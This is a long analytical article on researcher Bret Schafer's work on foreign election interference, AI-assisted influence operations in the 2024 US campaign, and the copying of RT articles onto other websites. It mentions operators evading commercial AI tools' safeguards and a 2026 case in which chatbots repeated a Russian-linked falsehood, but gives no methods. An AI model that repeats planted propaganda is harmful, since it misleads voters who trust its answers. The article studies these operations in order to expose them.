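# Bret Schafer on AI, foreign interference and the 2024 elections

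## Schafer's work and what he counts as election interference

Bret Schafer researches how governments use news media and the internet to shape opinion in other countries. During the 2024 US presidential campaign he was a senior fellow at the Alliance for Securing Democracy (ASD), a project of the German Marshall Fund, a policy institute in Washington. He led ASD's team on information manipulation and commented throughout the year on Russian, Chinese and Iranian attempts to reach American voters. According to the German Marshall Fund, he worked in television and film for more than ten years before he joined, and has a master's degree in public diplomacy.

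ASD merged into ISD-US, the American branch of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, on 1 January 2026, as ISD (2025) had announced the month before. Schafer is now Senior Director of Policy & Research, Information Operations, according to his ISD staff page, *Bret Schafer*.

A few terms recur in his work. An influence operation is an organised effort by a state or its agents to shape opinion in another country, openly or covertly. Election interference is a foreign attempt to affect an election by illegitimate means, though people disagree about which means are illegitimate. Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound or video on request. A deepfake is realistic but false sound, image or video made with AI. For example, two days before Slovakia's 2023 election, a fake recording spread in which a party leader seemed to discuss vote rigging. *Securing Election Infrastructure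 Against the Tactics of Foreign Malign Influence Operations* (2024), a guide that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with the FBI and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, lists the case under "voice cloning". A cheap fake is real footage that someone has cropped, edited simply or given a false caption, which requires no AI.

### Hamilton 2.0

Schafer created and managed Hamilton 2.0, a public website that collects what governments hostile to the United States publish under their own names. The first version covered Russia. According to the German Marshall Fund's *The Alliance for Securing Democracy Launches Hamilton 2.0 Dashboard*, it took in more than 140 diplomatic and media accounts on Twitter, four state-sponsored news sites and the television news of RT, the Russian state broadcaster. The Alliance for Securing Democracy later added China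 and Iran, and its *Hamilton 2.0 dashboard* now lists Telegram, YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok among its sources, along with foreign ministries' press releases and transcripts. Software translates the material and identifies its main topics.

ASD includes only sources that it can attribute directly to one of the three governments. It adopted that rule because of problems with an earlier tool, Hamilton 68, which ran from August 2017 to December 2018 and followed more than 600 Twitter accounts "linked, wittingly or unwittingly" to Russian influence activity. An algorithm chose the accounts from networks that engaged with Russian propaganda. ASD did not review every account, and it kept the names secret. Some accounts belonged to ordinary Americans, and critics accused the project of passing off domestic conservative talk as Russian. ASD replied that its published method said some accounts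 were real users, and that journalists and politicians had dropped the caveats. Racket News' *Hamilton 68* answered by quoting the original page, which described the accounts as selected "for their relationship to Russian-sponsored influence and disinformation campaigns". ASD did publish the caveats, but outsiders could not check a secret list. Hamilton 2.0 avoids this problem because anyone can look up an embassy's account.

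As a result, Hamilton 2.0 cannot detect fake personas, front websites, secret payments or stolen emails. It would not have identified the Russian money that US prosecutors alleged was behind the commentary company Tenet Media, or the fake American news sites run by the Iranian operation that Microsoft calls Storm-2035. ASD says the tool "provides the questions, not the answers". An account's appearance on the dashboard does not prove anything about its owner, because state outlets often repost people who have no tie to them.

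It also depends on the platforms and on money. Twitter cut off the dashboard's data feed on 13 July 2023, according to an older version of the Alliance for Securing Democracy (ASD)'s *Hamilton 2.0 dashboard*, though the current version lists the platform (now X) again. Since April 2025 rising costs have limited the display to the past 30 days, so readers who want data from autumn 2024 must request it from the archives held by ASD's successors. In an August 2023 interview with ASD, Schafer was already complaining of shrinking access to data, thin funding and political hostility, and he feared that the country was retreating "at exactly the wrong time". He named ChatGPT and other generative AI among the new threats, but he thought the propaganda itself was old and compared it to a film franchise in which the characters and settings change while the themes stay the same.

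### "Manufacturing Controversy"

Schafer's fullest statement on what counts as interference came out of a dispute over a visit by the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, to an army ammunition plant in Scranton, Pennsylvania. The plant makes artillery shells for Ukraine's forces. Zelenskyy went there on 22 September 2024, about six weeks before the election, and Pennsylvania was a swing state. Governor Josh Shapiro, Senator Bob Casey and Representative Matt Cartwright, all Democrats, joined him, and Casey and Cartwright faced close races. Fortune (2024) reported that two senior Pentagon officials responsible for weapons buying were also due to attend. RFE/RL observed that people might have forgotten the visit long ago if Zelenskyy had made it on any of his four earlier wartime trips.

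Republicans were angry. Zelenskyy had also told The New Yorker that JD Vance, Donald Trump's running mate, was "too radical". House Speaker Mike Johnson cancelled a meeting with Zelenskyy and demanded in an open letter that he fire Ukraine's ambassador. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reported that the House Oversight Committee had begun to investigate whether the White House, Shapiro's staff and Zelenskyy had coordinated to use government property to help Kamala Harris's campaign.

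Schafer responded on 1 October in "Manufacturing Controversy", an essay published by the Alliance for Securing Democracy. The essay opens with the Justice Department's indictment of three Iranians over the hacking of the Trump campaign, which was unsealed on 27 September. Schafer thought the case should have proved that the country could fight interference without partisanship, since a department under a Democratic president was prosecuting foreigners for trying to hurt a Republican. The factory visit drew the attention instead.

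He concedes that Zelenskyy may have been "unwise or undiplomatic" to appear in a swing state with only one party, and that whether the tour amounted to partisan campaigning is "a matter of opinion", though the subheading calls the visit partisan. He argues that a foreign leader's act can be partisan without being interference, and that this visit was not interference "under any definition advanced by the United States or any other democracy".

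To support this, Schafer cites official definitions. CISA's *Building Resilience to Foreign Interference, Misinformation Activities* (2019) covers "malign actions" by foreign governments or actors designed, among other things, to sow discord, manipulate public discourse or bias policy, with the aim of undermining the interests of the United States and its allies. The FBI's term, "foreign malign influence", which Schafer calls different but related, requires conduct that is "subversive, covert (or undeclared), coercive, or criminal". Australia's definition requires conduct that is "coercive, deceptive, clandestine, or corrupting". Schafer finds that the tour meets none of these conditions.

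Schafer compares the events in Scranton with the conduct of Viktor Orbán, then Hungary's prime minister. Orbán bypassed the Biden administration in March 2024 to visit Trump in Florida, wrote afterwards, "Come back and bring us peace, Mr. President!", and later told a conservative conference in Budapest, "Go Donald Trump!" This was a much plainer endorsement than anything in Scranton, and Johnson did not object to it. Schafer does not call Orbán's conduct interference either. He argues that foreign leaders are free to back candidates, and that most refrain because it is risky to bet on one side in a close race. He cites Britain's National Security Act 2023 as a law that distinguishes "open and transparent influence activities" from interference.

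His last premise is that calling both a photo opportunity and a criminal hack "election interference" makes the hack look less serious and gives the hackers cover. As evidence, he cites how Russian officials and media used Johnson's letter. Dmitry Medvedev, the former Russian president, mocked American complaints about Russian meddling by pointing to Zelenskyy in Pennsylvania, and several state outlets, including RT's official X account, posted the whole letter. This shows that Russian propagandists found the accusation useful, but not that anyone took the Iranian or Russian operations less seriously as a result.

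### The test applied to three cases

Schafer offers no definition of his own in the essay. The definitions he borrows suggest four questions to ask about a foreign actor, namely whether it concealed its role, whether it deceived people, whether it broke the law, and whether it intended harm. The FBI and Australian definitions join their terms with "or", so meeting any one of the criteria about method is enough. The CISA definition depends on the actor's purpose instead.

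Stealing campaign documents is a clear case of election interference. The Justice Department's *Three IRGC Cyber Actors Indicted for ‘Hack-and-Leak’ Operation* names Masoud Jalili, Seyyed Ali Aghamiri and Yaser Balaghi, employees of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, as the defendants. Prosecutors allege that from January 2020 the three men broke into the accounts of current and former officials, journalists and others. The men allegedly sent emails from accounts in the names of prominent Americans, built false login pages to capture passwords, and used private networks to hide their locations. Prosecutors say that around May 2024 they got into personal accounts of people connected with the Trump campaign and took internal documents and emails.

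Then they tried to pass on what they had stolen. Between 27 June and 3 July they emailed material to three people they believed were associated with Joe Biden's campaign, none of whom replied. From 22 July to the end of August they offered journalists documents about Trump's possible running mates, and told one that the information was "worth a good" article. The charges include wire fraud, aggravated identity theft and conspiracy to support a terrorist organisation. These are allegations, and the men are presumed innocent until convicted.

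On the prosecutors' account, the answer to all four questions is yes. The operation counts as interference even though the Biden associates ignored it, because none of the definitions requires an attempt to succeed. There is no crime called election interference, as the election-law professor Michael Morley explained in Sherman's (2025) fact-check for PolitiFact, *Was Zelenskyy's Pennsylvania visit 'election interference'?* The illegal acts are the hacking and the fraud. Sanctions law addresses interference more directly. OFAC's *Foreign Interference in U.S. Elections Sanctions Regulations* (2019) summarise a 2018 executive order by Trump that names two forms of interference: unauthorised access to election and campaign infrastructure, and the covert spread of propaganda. On the day of the unsealing, the Treasury sanctioned Jalili under that order and one other.

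By contrast, the method of the Scranton visit does not point to interference. The press reported the visit in advance, and a nine-minute video shows Zelenskyy touring the plant, thanking workers and writing on shells. Harris was not there, Shapiro attended as governor, and Zelenskyy met both Harris and Trump later that week. In July, Utah's Republican governor, Spencer Cox, had also hosted him at a meeting of the National Governors Association, where officials signed a memorandum between Utah and a Ukrainian province. Dov Levin, a political scientist who has catalogued 69 years of foreign interventions in elections, told Sherman that nothing in the visit was plausibly "covert, fraudulent, deceptive, or unlawful", which is close to the wording of a federal statute. Hidden coordination with the Harris campaign would have changed that conclusion, and the House committee set out to look for it.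 The accusation continued after the election. In February 2025 Vance, by then vice president, accused Zelenskyy in the Oval Office of having campaigned for the opposition in Pennsylvania, and PolitiFact rated a Facebook post that echoed the claim false.

Open state broadcasting, which Hamilton 2.0 collects, is harder to classify as influence or interference. When RT publishes a hostile report under its own name, it doesn't hide the source and usually breaks no law, so under the British distinction the report is influence. But a labelled broadcaster can still lie, and Australia's list includes "deceptive", so a false report could count as interference there. The CISA wording does not mention secrecy, so an open campaign to sow discord fits it well. Schafer's essay does not address this case. His method treats open propaganda as something to monitor, and his argument about Orbán implies that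 openness counts heavily in a speaker's favour. The same report would be interference if RT paid someone to publish it as their own.

His argument is most open to attack here. The 2024 guide by CISA and its partners says that foreign malign influence operations "may occur overtly or covertly", and describes them as hostile efforts to shape American policies, decisions and discourse. If openness does not excuse RT, it cannot excuse Zelenskyy either. He was in the United States to shape its policy on military aid, and the CISA definition that Schafer quotes includes attempts to "bias the development of policy". His visit falls outside that definition only because the definition requires a malign purpose against American interests. Most people would say that a wartime partner thanking munitions workers had no such purpose. A Republican who thought that aid to Ukraine harmed the United States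 might disagree, and the question would again become partisan, which Schafer wanted to avoid.

So "under any definition" is too confident. The claim holds for definitions based on method, but it holds for the CISA definition only if the reader already accepts that Zelenskyy meant no harm. Asaf Lubin, a law professor whom Sherman consulted, said that no comprehensive definition of foreign election interference exists. Schafer could reply that the guide is about malign influence, which he had set apart as a related term. Evidence can also settle questions of method. Investigators can trace a false login page or a hidden payment, whereas a dispute over a foreign leader's motives may never end. The narrower test seems better for sorting cases during a campaign, provided nobody takes "not interference" to mean harmless.

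Graham Brookie, founder of the Digital Forensic Research Lab at the Atlantic Council, another Washington policy institute, distinguished influence from interference differently. In a PBS NewsHour interview by Bennett, Sagalyn and Taraporevala on 23 October 2024, he said that influence operations aim at public opinion, while interference operations aim to make people do something. His examples of interference were political violence and the disruption of voting. Brookie classifies an operation by what the foreign state wants from its audience, while Schafer looks mostly at the methods it uses.

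The two tests often agree, but not always. Brookie called a fake video smearing Harris's running mate, Tim Walz, which US intelligence had attributed to Russia, a "cheapfake" because the speaker posed as a real person and the story was false. (This is a looser use of the word than the one given above, since the footage was not a real scene misdescribed.) The video was covert and deceptive, so it is interference by Schafer's test, but by Brookie's it is influence unless it was meant to push viewers to act. If a state broadcaster openly urged Americans to block polling stations, that would be interference by Brookie's test, while Schafer would have to rely on the FBI's word "subversive" to call it that. The Iranian leak is hard to classify by Brookie's test, though he thought Iran readier than the others to cross into interference. Its immediate aim was to damage a candidate in the eyes of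 voters, which seems like influence unless voting itself counts as an act, in which case Orbán's "Go Donald Trump!" would also be interference.

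## What AI added to the operations exposed in 2024

Most of the covert operations that officials and technology companies exposed during the 2024 campaign made some use of generative AI. All of them hid who was behind them, so they count as interference by Schafer's test. It is harder to establish how much AI helped them. Schafer's clearest comment on the subject, from June 2024, was about videos that did not need AI.

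Several misleading clips of President Biden spread widely that month. PolitiFact's *Cheap fake videos and the phrase itself* lists three, which supposedly showed him sitting on an invisible chair in France, wandering off from an event in Italy, and freezing on stage at a Los Angeles fundraiser. The Republican National Committee posted a version of the Italian clip, from the G7 summit, that left out the paratroopers he was interacting with, Columbia Journalism Review later recounted. The clips drew millions of views, according to ABC News' *Seeing is believing*. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Bret Schafer quoted in The Guardian on Social Media Videos* (2024) quotes Schafer as telling the newspaper that this "old-fashioned, sort of low-level kind of manipulation" had been "perfectly capable" of misleading people for a long time.

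His point was only that a misleading video does not require AI. American partisans, some of whom already had large audiences, spread these clips, so the episode is poor evidence about foreign operations. Better evidence came in September, when US intelligence officials described a video in which a woman falsely claimed that Kamala Harris had injured her in a hit-and-run in 2011. Russian operatives had simply staged it, as Michigan Public's *U.S. officials say Russia is embracing AI for its election influence efforts* (2024) reported.

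In April, Microsoft had reached a view close to Schafer's. According to its report *Russian US election interference targets support for Ukraine after slow start*, elaborate deepfakes of world leaders had not caused mass deception, and audiences were more likely to share simple forgeries, such as a false story carrying a real news agency's logo. Schafer is not known to have commented publicly on that report or on the one OpenAI published in May.

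### The bot farm on X

In July 2024 the Justice Department announced that it had searched 968 accounts on X and seized two web domains that Russian operators had used to register the accounts. The FBI worked on the case with US Cyber Command's Cyber National Mission Force and with Canadian and Dutch agencies. X had already suspended many of the accounts and then suspended the rest.

According to the affidavits, RT's leaders had wanted new ways to distribute material beyond television since at least 2022. A deputy editor-in-chief at RT led the development of software that could create and run fake accounts in bulk. CyberScoop identifies the software as Meliorator. In early 2023 an officer of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, set up a private intelligence organisation with the Kremlin's approval and money. Its members, who included RT employees, had access to the accounts.

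AI helped invent the people who seemed to be posting. "Ricardo Abbott" of Minneapolis shared a video in which Vladimir Putin described parts of Poland, Ukraine and Lithuania as gifts from the Russian forces that had driven out the Nazis. "Sue Williamson", supposedly from a city called Gresham, shared another in which Putin denied that the war in Ukraine was about territory. A third post was a reply to a candidate for federal office, also with a video of Putin. The personas were new and synthetic, but much of what they shared was footage of Putin making his usual case. People still had to buy the domains, set up the email servers used to register the accounts, and build the software.

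The Justice Department gave no figure for the audience. Bond noted in *How Russia is using artificial intelligence in its propaganda operations* that the accounts in the government's screenshots had very few followers, and that X did not answer questions about the total. This is thin evidence, since prosecutors picked those few accounts as examples. The saving in labour is clearer. Clement Briens, an analyst at the security company Recorded Future, told Bond that AI had cut costs more than a hundredfold compared with paying professional trolls in countries such as Macedonia or the Philippines.

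### Doppelganger

Doppelganger was an older and larger operation. Researchers at EU DisinfoLab identified it in 2022, and its operators had since posed as NATO, the German police and the French foreign ministry as well as news organisations, according to Michigan Public's *U.S. accuses Russia of sophisticated influence campaigns against U.S. voters*. They registered web addresses that closely resembled real ones, such as washingtonpost.pm, and filled the sites with propaganda under the newspaper's name. They also invented outlets, including one called Recent Reliable News.

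On 4 September 2024 the Justice Department announced the seizure of 32 of the operation's domains. An FBI affidavit names three Russian organisations as the operators: Social Design Agency, Structura and ANO Dialog. They allegedly worked under the direction of the Russian presidential administration, particularly its first deputy chief of staff, Sergei Kiriyenko.

OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024), published three months earlier, gave the fullest account of how Doppelganger used AI. People working for Doppelganger had used OpenAI's models to write comments in five languages for X and the meme site 9GAG, translate and edit articles, write headlines, and turn news articles into Facebook posts. The Justice Department added that the operators had made some of their paid advertisements with AI tools. These were ordinary office tasks, and none involved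 a convincing deepfake of a candidate.

People decided what the operation should argue and to whom. The FBI obtained notes of strategy meetings and proposals with titles such as "Good Old USA Project" and "The Guerilla Media Campaign". NBC News' *How some of the internet's most popular pro-Trump pundits* quotes planners who saw "no point of justifying Russia" to Americans. They wanted instead to exploit conservative fears about crime, censorship and immigration, and to present aid to Ukraine as wasted money. To bring readers to the sites, the operators bought advertisements, used influencers and ran fake profiles that posted links.

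OpenAI rated the reach of Doppelganger and four other operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6. None scored above 2, which means activity on several platforms without any spread into real communities. Renée DiResta, who studies online propaganda, said in an interview carried by WHRO (2024) that the operations failed to spread because the platforms kept removing the accounts and nobody with a good reputation or a large following shared their posts.

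OpenAI had an interest in finding little harm because it was judging the misuse of its own product, and its rating covers only the period up to May. But it reached the same conclusion in a later report before the election. According to Straight Arrow News' *OpenAI*, that report found that no operation had gone viral or built a lasting audience. DiResta, who had no such interest, described the same weakness.

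### The Iranian and Chinese operations

Less is public about Storm-2035. Krystyna Sikora, a research assistant at ASD, noted in the German Marshall Fund's *DOJ vs. Doppelganger* (2024) that in August 2024 Microsoft had found four websites posing as American news outlets and linked them to this Iranian group. OpenAI announced the same month that it had banned ChatGPT accounts the operation had used to write articles and social media comments. Most of the posts OpenAI identified drew few or no likes, shares or comments.

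In September, US intelligence officials said Iran was using AI to write social media posts and fake stories for sites posing as news outlets, in English and Spanish, according to Michigan Public. The material targeted Americans across the political spectrum and dealt with the war in Gaza and the presidential candidates. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Securing Democracy Dispatch* from the same month mentions a wider set of at least 19 websites linked to the Iranian government, which targeted minority groups and veterans and published some AI-generated content.

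Schafer told The New York Times that Iran was "not concerned about blowback" and could therefore "be pretty aggressive", according to another dispatch from the Alliance for Securing Democracy. This explanation of Iran's conduct doesn't involve technology, and it fits the hacking of the Trump campaign with stolen passwords better than one based on AI.

Spamouflage is a long-running Chinese network of fake accounts. In 2023 Meta, the owner of Facebook, linked it to people associated with Chinese law enforcement. OpenAI found that its operators had used AI models to study public social media activity, to debug code for websites and databases, and to write posts in Chinese, English, Japanese and Korean. The posts appeared on X, Medium and Blogspot. Spamouflage too scored no higher than 2 on the Breakout Scale.

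Microsoft thought Chinese operators were better than Russian ones at using AI for images, memes and videos. US intelligence officials had found no Chinese operation that used AI to target the outcome of voting in the United States. They thought China cared more about its own image, divisive topics such as drugs and abortion, and races below the presidential level. The Chinese efforts continued after the election. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two more clusters of accounts, probably from China, that the company had banned.

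### Tenet Media

On the day of the Doppelganger seizures, prosecutors unsealed charges over an operation that paid to reach an audience. The Justice Department's *Two RT Employees Indicted For Covertly Funding And Directing U.S. Company* names the defendants as Kostiantyn Kalashnikov and Elena Afanasyeva, who are at large. They are charged with conspiring to launder money and to violate the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which requires people who work for foreign governments to register. Both are presumed innocent.

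Prosecutors allege that RT sent about $9.7 million to a company in Tennessee between October 2023 and August 2024. That was nearly 90% of the money the company took in. The transfers came from shell companies in Turkey, the United Arab Emirates and Mauritius, and one was labeled as the purchase of an iPhone. Journalists soon identified the company as Tenet Media, which published videos by six right-wing commentators, including Tim Pool, Dave Rubin and Benny Johnson.

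According to Michigan Public's *How Russian operatives covertly hired U.S. influencers to create viral videos* (2024), the indictment alleges that the founders knew their backers were Russian, while some commentators were told the money came from a wealthy European banker, "Eduard Grigoriann", who did not exist. One commentator received $400,000 a month for four videos a week, plus a $100,000 signing bonus. Pool, Rubin and Johnson described themselves as victims, and Pool said he alone had editorial control of his show.

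The Russians tried to steer the company. Afanasyeva, using false names, allegedly posted hundreds of videos or directed others to post them. After the terrorist attack on a Moscow concert hall in March 2024, she asked a founder to focus on "the Ukraine/U.S. angle", although the Islamic State had claimed responsibility. A producer objected to posting a video of an American commentator in a Russian grocery shop because it felt like "overt shilling", but then agreed. The Justice Department's announcement mentions no use of AI in any of this.

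Schafer told DW News that the commentators in the case were "unwitting" but that "they were targets for a specific reason", and noted that some had expressed anti-Ukrainian opinions. He called them "divisive" and "influential" in an interview with NBC News. He also discussed the indictment on CNN, but the Alliance for Securing Democracy published only a notice of that interview that didn't quote him.

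Schafer told NBC News that Russia had secretly financed sympathetic news organisations and content creators since the Cold War, but had rarely if ever managed to use people with followings this large. He added that Russian money "does not mean that the content actually is pro-Russian". Russia finds and supports people whose views already suit it, so recipients can believe that nobody is telling them what to say. Media Bias Detector's *Worried about the Russians dividing America* supports him, finding that pro-Russian talking points did not feature particularly heavily in Tenet's output.

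Tenet posted nearly 2,000 videos, which drew more than 16 million views on YouTube. That is far more attention than anyone has documented for the AI-assisted accounts and websites. But it is modest for the money, at roughly 60 cents per YouTube view, not counting views on other platforms. Media Bias Detector calculated that Tenet's videos averaged 13,800 views each, compared with 180,000 for Fox and 706,000 for Tucker Carlson. According to NBC News, an RT employee complained that the commentators were not promoting Tenet's videos enough and demanded "at least one share per day".

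The commentators' own accounts reached people much more easily than Tenet's channel did. DFRLab's *US catches Russia red-handed attempting to manipulate 2024 presidential election* found that the six commentators' posts distancing themselves from the scheme drew more than 11 million views within two weeks of the indictment. Tenet's YouTube channel took about ten months to reach 16 million. Views on X and YouTube are not strictly comparable, and the posts were about a newsworthy scandal, but the gap suggests that RT had hired popular people without gaining most of their audience. The political scientist Scott Radnitz told PolitiFact he doubted that Russia had got much for its money, because the commentators were "paid to do what they were already doing".

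### Whether cheaper production matters

These cases fit an argument that Schafer did not set out in full. AI makes propaganda cheaper to produce, but it does not provide an audience, and propaganda has no effect until it reaches people.

The premise about cost comes from others, chiefly Briens and OpenAI, which found that AI let operators write more text with fewer language errors. An unsigned Alliance for Securing Democracy announcement of an event Schafer took part in calls generative AI a "low-cost weapon", but those are not his words. OpenAI also stated the premise about audiences most directly, under the heading "Distribution matters". DiResta applied it to Tenet, writing that buying real influencers is a better use of money than inventing people, because influencers "bring their own trusting audiences". Schafer observed that older methods mislead people perfectly well and recognised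 that the Tenet case was unusual because of its commentators' followings, but neither remark is a claim about what AI cannot do.

US intelligence officials made nearly the same argument in September 2024. An official from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence called AI "a malign influence accelerant, not yet a revolutionary influence tool". The official named three obstacles that foreign operators had been slow to overcome: getting past the safeguards in commercial AI tools without detection, developing sophisticated models of their own, and targeting and distributing what they made. Only the last concerns the audience, so the officials evidently thought that production was still a constraint too, and their assessment could change as the tools improved.

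Missing budget figures also weaken the comparison between Tenet and the other operations, since an operation that reaches few people may still be worth running if it costs little. Tenet had nearly $10 million, but nobody has published comparable budgets for the bot farm, Storm-2035 or Spamouflage. The only figure for Doppelganger is a partial one, Meta's estimate that the network DFRLab helped to uncover in 2022 had spent $105,000 on advertising.

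The best reply to the argument is that AI could increase reach by making posts cheaper, without making any single post more convincing or supplying an audience directly. Suppose, for illustration, that each fake post has one chance in 100,000 of catching on. An operator who can afford 10,000 posts should expect 0.1 successes. If costs fall a hundredfold, the same money pays for a million posts, and the expected number rises to 10.

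AI may also make each post more effective. PolitiFact's *How generative AI could help foreign adversaries* cites the researcher Kenton Thibaut, who said that China had been moving from generic praise of itself towards messages that match local audiences' interests. US officials thought AI was already helping Russia and Iran to tailor their material faster and more convincingly. Microsoft found that fake audio did better than fake video, a supposed private phone call better than a public speech, and impersonations of little-known people better than those of world leaders. It also found that real material altered with AI was more influential than material generated entirely by AI.

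Schafer's colleague Rachael Dean Wilson was more alarmed than he was and thought AI could "supercharge everything". But according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy, she said a fake could affect the vote "if spread with the right timing or with the right message", so its effect would still depend on distribution.

The 2024 record gives the reply little support. Operators produced more, but OpenAI found no breakout in May or in its later report. The arithmetic above assumes that each post has a separate chance of success, but a thousand posts from accounts that nobody follows all fail for the same reason, and a platform can remove the accounts together. Researchers can count only detected operations, though, so a well-made fake that spread without anyone tracing it to a foreign state would not appear in these reports.

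Later events have given more reason to doubt the claim that AI does not supply an audience. On 20 October 2026, a day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated appeared online and falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, of misconduct. Jessica Brandt, a former director of the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, linked the video to Russia in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* and reported that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools had repeated its falsehoods. People who ask a chatbot a question are already attentive, and many of them trust the answer. An operator who gets a false story into that answer needs neither followers nor a paid commentator. This is a single case, and it does not establish how many voters saw the chatbots' answers, but the 2024 argument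 did not consider that AI could deliver propaganda as well as make it.

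## How Russian state media hid its origin in the United States and Europe

RT's ordinary articles also reached people who did not know they were reading RT, because hundreds of other websites copied them. Researchers use the term "information laundering" for republishing propaganda through other outlets so that readers cannot see where it came from. The Soviet KGB did something similar when it used a newspaper in India to claim that AIDS came from a US government laboratory in Maryland. Other people repeated the story, some in good faith, and it eventually reached the CBS Evening News.

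Unlabelled copies of RT's content hide the source from readers in both the United States and the EU, but in the EU they also get round a ban. The EU banned RT on 2 March 2022, days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The United States did not, and RT's own site still appears in American search results.

### From RT to the "San Francisco Telegraph"

The San Francisco Telegraph was an invented newspaper, unlike the real ones that Doppelganger imitated. Schafer, Benzoni and colleagues (2024) found in *The Russian Propaganda Nesting Doll* that it took much of its news from RT. It republished articles from RT.com with the byline "by the San Francisco Telegraph", without crediting or linking to RT. Search engines listed the copies under the Telegraph's web address, so a block on RT.com did not affect them. Readers who found them saw what looked like a local newspaper.

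The ASD researchers found only four copies of RT articles on the Telegraph's site. In an earlier case, they followed a single article more closely, a January 2023 RT report on Edward Snowden's reaction to the news that President Biden had mishandled classified documents. When they searched for it from inside the EU, where Microsoft's Bing blocked the original, the top three results were all copies. The third was on littlerockarnews.com, which mixed local politics and sport from Little Rock, Arkansas, with world news from RT.

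The site had changed the headline from "Snowden identifies 'real scandal' regarding Biden docs" to "Snowden reveals 'actual scandal' round Biden docs". Software had apparently reworded the text too, since "classified materials" had become "delicate supplies". The article was credited to "Judy Allen", supposedly a research journalist, who published dozens of articles a day and whose portrait was probably AI-generated. The same text appeared on an Albuquerque site under another invented name. ASD linked both sites to a network, now offline, of more than 150 supposed local news outlets.

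### The study of roughly 400 websites

Schafer is listed first among the study's five authors. Peter Benzoni also worked at ASD, Kamila Koronska and Richard Rogers at the University of Amsterdam, and Kevin Reyes at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue. They published the study on 30 May 2024, a week before voting began in the European Parliament elections. The study has no breakdown of who did what, so the findings should be credited to all five.

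They collected 1,547 articles that RT published in English in 2023. Of these, 490 were opinion pieces, which have distinctive wording and usually a named writer, and the rest had "Zelensky" or "NATO" in the headline. They put each article through the Information Laundromat, a free tool they had developed that looks for matching text using four search engines, a news database and a plagiarism checker. They ran the searches as if from the United States and from Belgium.

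The tool scores each match from 0 to 100% using a technique called gestalt string matching. The standard form of this technique finds the longest run of characters that two texts share, repeats the search on either side of it, and divides twice the number of matched characters by the combined length of the texts. If a website copies a 4,000-character article exactly but adds 2,000 characters of menus and other headlines, the score is 8,000 divided by 10,000, or 80%. For this reason, the researchers did not require perfect matches.

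The researchers applied their thresholds to whole websites. A site needed one link to qualify if its links averaged 80% or more, two if they averaged between 70% and 80%, and three if they averaged between 60% and 70%. Sites below 60% were supposed to be dropped, but the published list includes Facebook at 59.4% and the financial blog Zero Hedge at 59.7%, which a footnote describes as excluded. The first search produced more than 60,000 links on 3,600 sites. Filtering left 391 sites, and the researchers removed five false matches by hand, leaving 386. They estimated that a fuller check would remove about 20 more at most, and that they had missed more sites than they had wrongly included.

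The 386 sites had little in common. At least 88 were aggregators, which collect headlines or articles from many outlets. Others belonged to Iranian and Cambodian state media, the Lebanese militia Hezbollah, the American conspiracy theorist Alex Jones and a Catholic ministry in Texas. Man Stuff News offered advice on grilling and took almost all its world news from RT. Some sites had taken over abandoned web addresses, including one previously used to sell women's formal wear. Reddit and YouTube were on the list even though both had banned RT. Reddit users linked to copies of RT articles instead of to RT.com, and people had uploaded more than a hundred YouTube videos in which a synthetic voice read RT articles, though few viewers engaged with them.

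Schafer and colleagues admit that they "take some liberties" with the word laundering, because some of these sites openly credited RT. They give three reasons for using it anyway: readers may still miss the source, a copy may be the only way for RT to reach people where it is blocked, and RT benefits whether or not it knows about the copying. The second and third reasons explain why the copying matters, but they don't show that a clearly credited article was laundered. The figure of roughly 400 is better read as a count of sites that republished RT, some of which hid the source.

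The method also cannot establish whether anyone ordered the copying. The researchers assumed that most of the sites were not part of a coordinated effort, and found that fewer than half had any means of making money. Krystyna Sikora nevertheless called the sites "a network" in an article for the German Marshall Fund that September, which suggests more organisation than the evidence supports. RT did not object to the copying. It said it was "very glad" that its content was so popular, according to The New York Times' *Europe Banned Russia's RT Network. Its Content Is Still Spreading* (2024).

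This affects whether the copying counts as interference by Schafer's test. If a blogger copies RT without asking and removes its name, the blogger, not Russia, has hidden the source. By contrast, RT's parent company, TV-Novosti, itself registered swentr.site three days after the EU ban, but the site looks exactly like RT, so it evades search filters more than it deceives readers. A site that Russia secretly ran as a local newspaper would clearly be interference, but the study does not establish that the San Francisco Telegraph was one.

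Schafer objects to the republishing regardless of who was responsible for it. In the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *New Information Laundromat tool used to analyze how RT.com skirts sanctions*, he said that it "strips news consumers of the context that they need" to judge what they read. He also called the results "the tip of the Russian propaganda iceberg" in a remark to The New York Times that the Alliance reproduced. This is a reasonable description of the number of copies, because the study covered one outlet in one language, looked at no more than 40 results from each search engine, and would usually miss translated or heavily reworded text. But the researchers did not measure how many people read the copies, so the number of websites is weak evidence of the size of the audience.

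### Whether the restrictions on RT worked

ASD repeated the exercise during the American campaign, searching for new articles from RT and its Spanish-language service between 1 September and 30 October 2024. It published the results in the last week before the election, without naming an author. Of the 20 sites that most often carried RT's English articles, 17 had already appeared in the May study and had evidently continued despite the publicity.

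The most frequent republisher of RT articles was the main site of the Big News Network, a company with more than 500 websites that pose as local, regional or national outlets, such as the Chicago Chronicle. ASD found nearly 600 RT articles on the main site alone. Bing returned 472 of these and Google only 69, so how likely readers were to find a copy may have depended heavily on their search engine. Most of the Big News Network's copies named RT as the source.

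ASD also found a new exact copy of RT's site, rurtnews.com, registered in April 2024. It shared a Google Analytics identifier, a code that site owners use to count visitors, with RT.com and swentr.site. This is much stronger evidence of Russian control than matching text, because few people who copy articles would also send their visitor statistics to someone else's account. Facebook users were sharing links to rurtnews.com in late October, although Meta had banned RT the month before. Even so, ASD judged that Meta had mostly succeeded in blocking sites with clear ties to Russian state media.

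According to the Alliance for Securing Democracy, Schafer had told The New York Times in September that such bans probably did not stop RT's committed followers, but did damage its "ability to span platforms, to reach new audiences" who were not looking for it. The May study complicates this view, because people who stumble on a copy in a search are also not looking for RT. Both can be true if the copies replace only part of the audience that RT lost. These studies show that RT's content got past the bans, but they do not establish that the bans failed, because they did not compare RT's readership before and after.

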